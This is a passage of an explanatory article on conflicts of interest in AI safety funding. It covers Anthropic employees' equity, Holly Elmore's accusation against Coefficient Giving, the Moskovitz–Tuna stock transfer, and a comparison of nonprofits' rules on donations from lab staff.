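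One reason was that he could give some of it away. He thought many effective altruists should be glad that Anthropic's employees hadn't refused their shares, though this depended on how much the employees donated and to what. He also wanted the money for his own security, for the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and perhaps for raising children.

He was also unsure whether refusing would set a good example. If only safety staff gave up their equity, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and some strong researchers would choose to do that work instead. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would avoid this, but one employee can't make that change alone.

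Carlsmith plans to live in a way that would let him quit, or lose the value of his shares, without hardship. He may give the shares up later, for instance if he gains more influence over the company's decisions. The first precaution seems useful, but the second is weaker because he would still own the shares while deciding whether they were biasing him.

One reader argued that, as a basic precaution, someone in Carlsmith's position shouldn't have a fortune to lose if he finds a model unsafe. The reader wasn't suggesting that Carlsmith would knowingly trade lives for money. The evidence about a dangerous model will probably be ambiguous, and even honorable people tend to rationalize in such cases, much as the students did when they misjudged a lawsuit after learning which side they were on.

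Another Anthropic employee said they rarely thought about the value of their stock when arguing for safety measures that would cost the company money. They thought friends, status and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings biased them much more. Someone replied, fairly, that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. But if the employee is right about friends and status, selling the shares would remove only a small part of the bias, and living among people who disagree with Anthropic might do more.

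Owning stock can even make a warning more persuasive. An employee who asks colleagues to delay a profitable model can say that she will lose money too. This works less well with the public, because many people assume that talk of extinction is meant to advertise AI, and they find a critic with no shares easier to believe.

Carlsmith's arrangement with Anthropic also shows a limit on what lab donors can share. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, though he can write freely about other subjects as long as he speaks only for himself. A lab donor might have an excellent reason for backing an obscure research group but be unable to reveal it, so other funders would have to trust her where her inside knowledge was most valuable. Carlsmith did publish his views in detail before he joined, which few other employees have done, so readers can later check whether his views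 have changed.

### Holly Elmore's accusation

Holly Elmore believes that Anthropic's interests have already determined who gets funded. She says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for refusing to consider a pause, either as a policy or as an advocacy cause. She now thinks Open Philanthropy lied to her because it wanted Anthropic to win.

Coefficient Giving had close ties to Anthropic through its former head, Karnofsky, and its funder, Moskovitz. Anthropic hired Karnofsky, who had also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls the organization "a favorite of Anthropic executives".

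These ties give Coefficient a motive for turning Elmore down, but they don't show that it acted on that motive. Other reasons are plausible. Good Ventures is a private foundation, and the law severely limits its support for lobbying. It has also backed away from many kinds of controversial work. Todd reported that it had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and organizations linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Only some of these groups want to restrain Anthropic, so a dislike of controversy explains the list better than loyalty to the company does.

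Elmore has also said that PauseAI US gets support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. A funder with a stake in the company can therefore still support people who want to halt its work.

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, printed Elmore's accusation without a direct reply. Coefficient's statement for the article was about working with more donors. Its chief executive has said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", but that doesn't answer Elmore, because Anthropic also says it wants regulation. Coefficient could answer better by explaining how it decided against pause advocacy and whether anyone with a personal or financial tie to Anthropic took part in the decision.

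### Moving a stake into a nonprofit

Moskovitz and Tuna tried to reduce their conflict of interest in 2025 by moving Anthropic stock into a nonprofit, so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. This matters for the whole field because they influence its largest funder. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and that the couple works closely with Coefficient, which they co-founded.

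It isn't clear how much of their stock the couple moved. Their spokesperson's account suggests it was the whole stake. Longterm Wiki, a compiled reference site and weak source, says it was a $500 million portion, and estimates that Moskovitz's full stake was worth $3 billion to $9 billion in January 2026. If both figures are right, the couple kept most of their shares. But the estimate of the full stake could be too high, or the $500 million could be based on an older share price. Another page on the site, *Dustin Moskovitz*, refers to a $500 million stake without calling it a portion.

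After the transfer, the couple won't get richer if those shares rise. But the nonprofit will have more to give away, so anyone who cares about its grants still has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Selling the shares and buying a broad index fund would mostly remove that reason. Neither the transfer nor a sale would affect the couple's friendships or their opinion of the company.

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose money also backed AI safety work, invested $500 million in Anthropic. The stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went toward repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two other major funders of AI safety, have also had money in Anthropic. A nonprofit that wanted no connection to the company's shareholders would have had to turn down much of the field's funding.

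### What the donation rules miss

Nonprofits that might receive lab donors' money handle conflicts of interest in very different ways. The table gives their rules as Transformer reported them in March 2026, along with Epoch AI's own published list of larger donors and Anthropic's rules for reviewers.

| Organization | Rule | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions | Gifts from the people whose decisions it assesses | Other lab employees and former staff, unless its stricter practice excludes them |
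| Tarbell Center | No money from frontier AI companies or their employees | Gifts from current staff | Former staff and gifts through other funders |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large labs and lists its larger donors | Some hidden funding | Dependence on the labs |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published policy on gifts from lab employees | Nothing that outsiders can check | Any gift they choose to accept |
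| Anthropic, when it picks reviewers | No financial interest or close personal relationships | Reviewers who own its stock | Cash gifts from its employees |

METR has the most reason to be strict, since Anthropic and OpenAI both need evaluators that the public will believe. It told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect both its impartiality and the appearance of it. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone from METR said the goal was to be a "minimally-conflicted" organization that explains risks without trying to persuade anyone. But if less careful evaluators accept donations that METR refuses, they may be able to hire more people and test more models than METR can.

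Former employees are the most obvious gap in a rule that applies only to employees. An engineer who leaves Anthropic with $20 million of its stock keeps the same financial interest, but the rule no longer covers her. A new employee whose shares haven't vested might have much less at stake, yet the rule would exclude him. Asking donors whether they own equity in a lab would identify conflicts more accurately than asking where they work.

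Gifts can also pass through other organizations. Tarbell doesn't accept donations from lab employees, but it accepts money from Coefficient and Longview, both of which help outside donors give to AI safety. An Anthropic employee's contribution to one of their funds could reach Tarbell without breaking its rule. This is less worrying than a direct gift, because she couldn't withdraw her support from Tarbell alone to punish it for a critical article. But the fund's managers want her to keep giving, so they might become cautious on her behalf.

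Some people in the movement want most of the new money to go through such funds, which would save employees from hundreds of separate appeals. Others object that there are only a few funds and that they tend to agree with one another. If the funds all avoided the same critics, donors with different opinions would end up supporting the same groups.

Anonymous gifts can defeat any of these rules. A nonprofit that excludes lab staff would have to ask who was behind each gift from a donor-advised fund, and refuse the money if it got no answer. In politics, Transformer has criticized AI safety campaigners for using a 501(c)(4) group to hide their funders while demanding openness from the labs.

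Epoch AI relies more on disclosure, which lets readers judge its work with its funding in mind. That is better than secrecy, but people who learn of a conflict often adjust too little for it, as the students in the coin-jar experiment did. Disclosure also doesn't reduce the financial dependence of an organization that would have to lay off half its staff if one lab's employees stopped giving.

A cap would deal with that problem directly. If a nonprofit took no more than 20% of its budget from people with equity in any one lab, it could lose all of those donors after a critical report and still pay most of its staff. But it would have to turn down money in good years and raise the other 80% from people without a stake in that lab.
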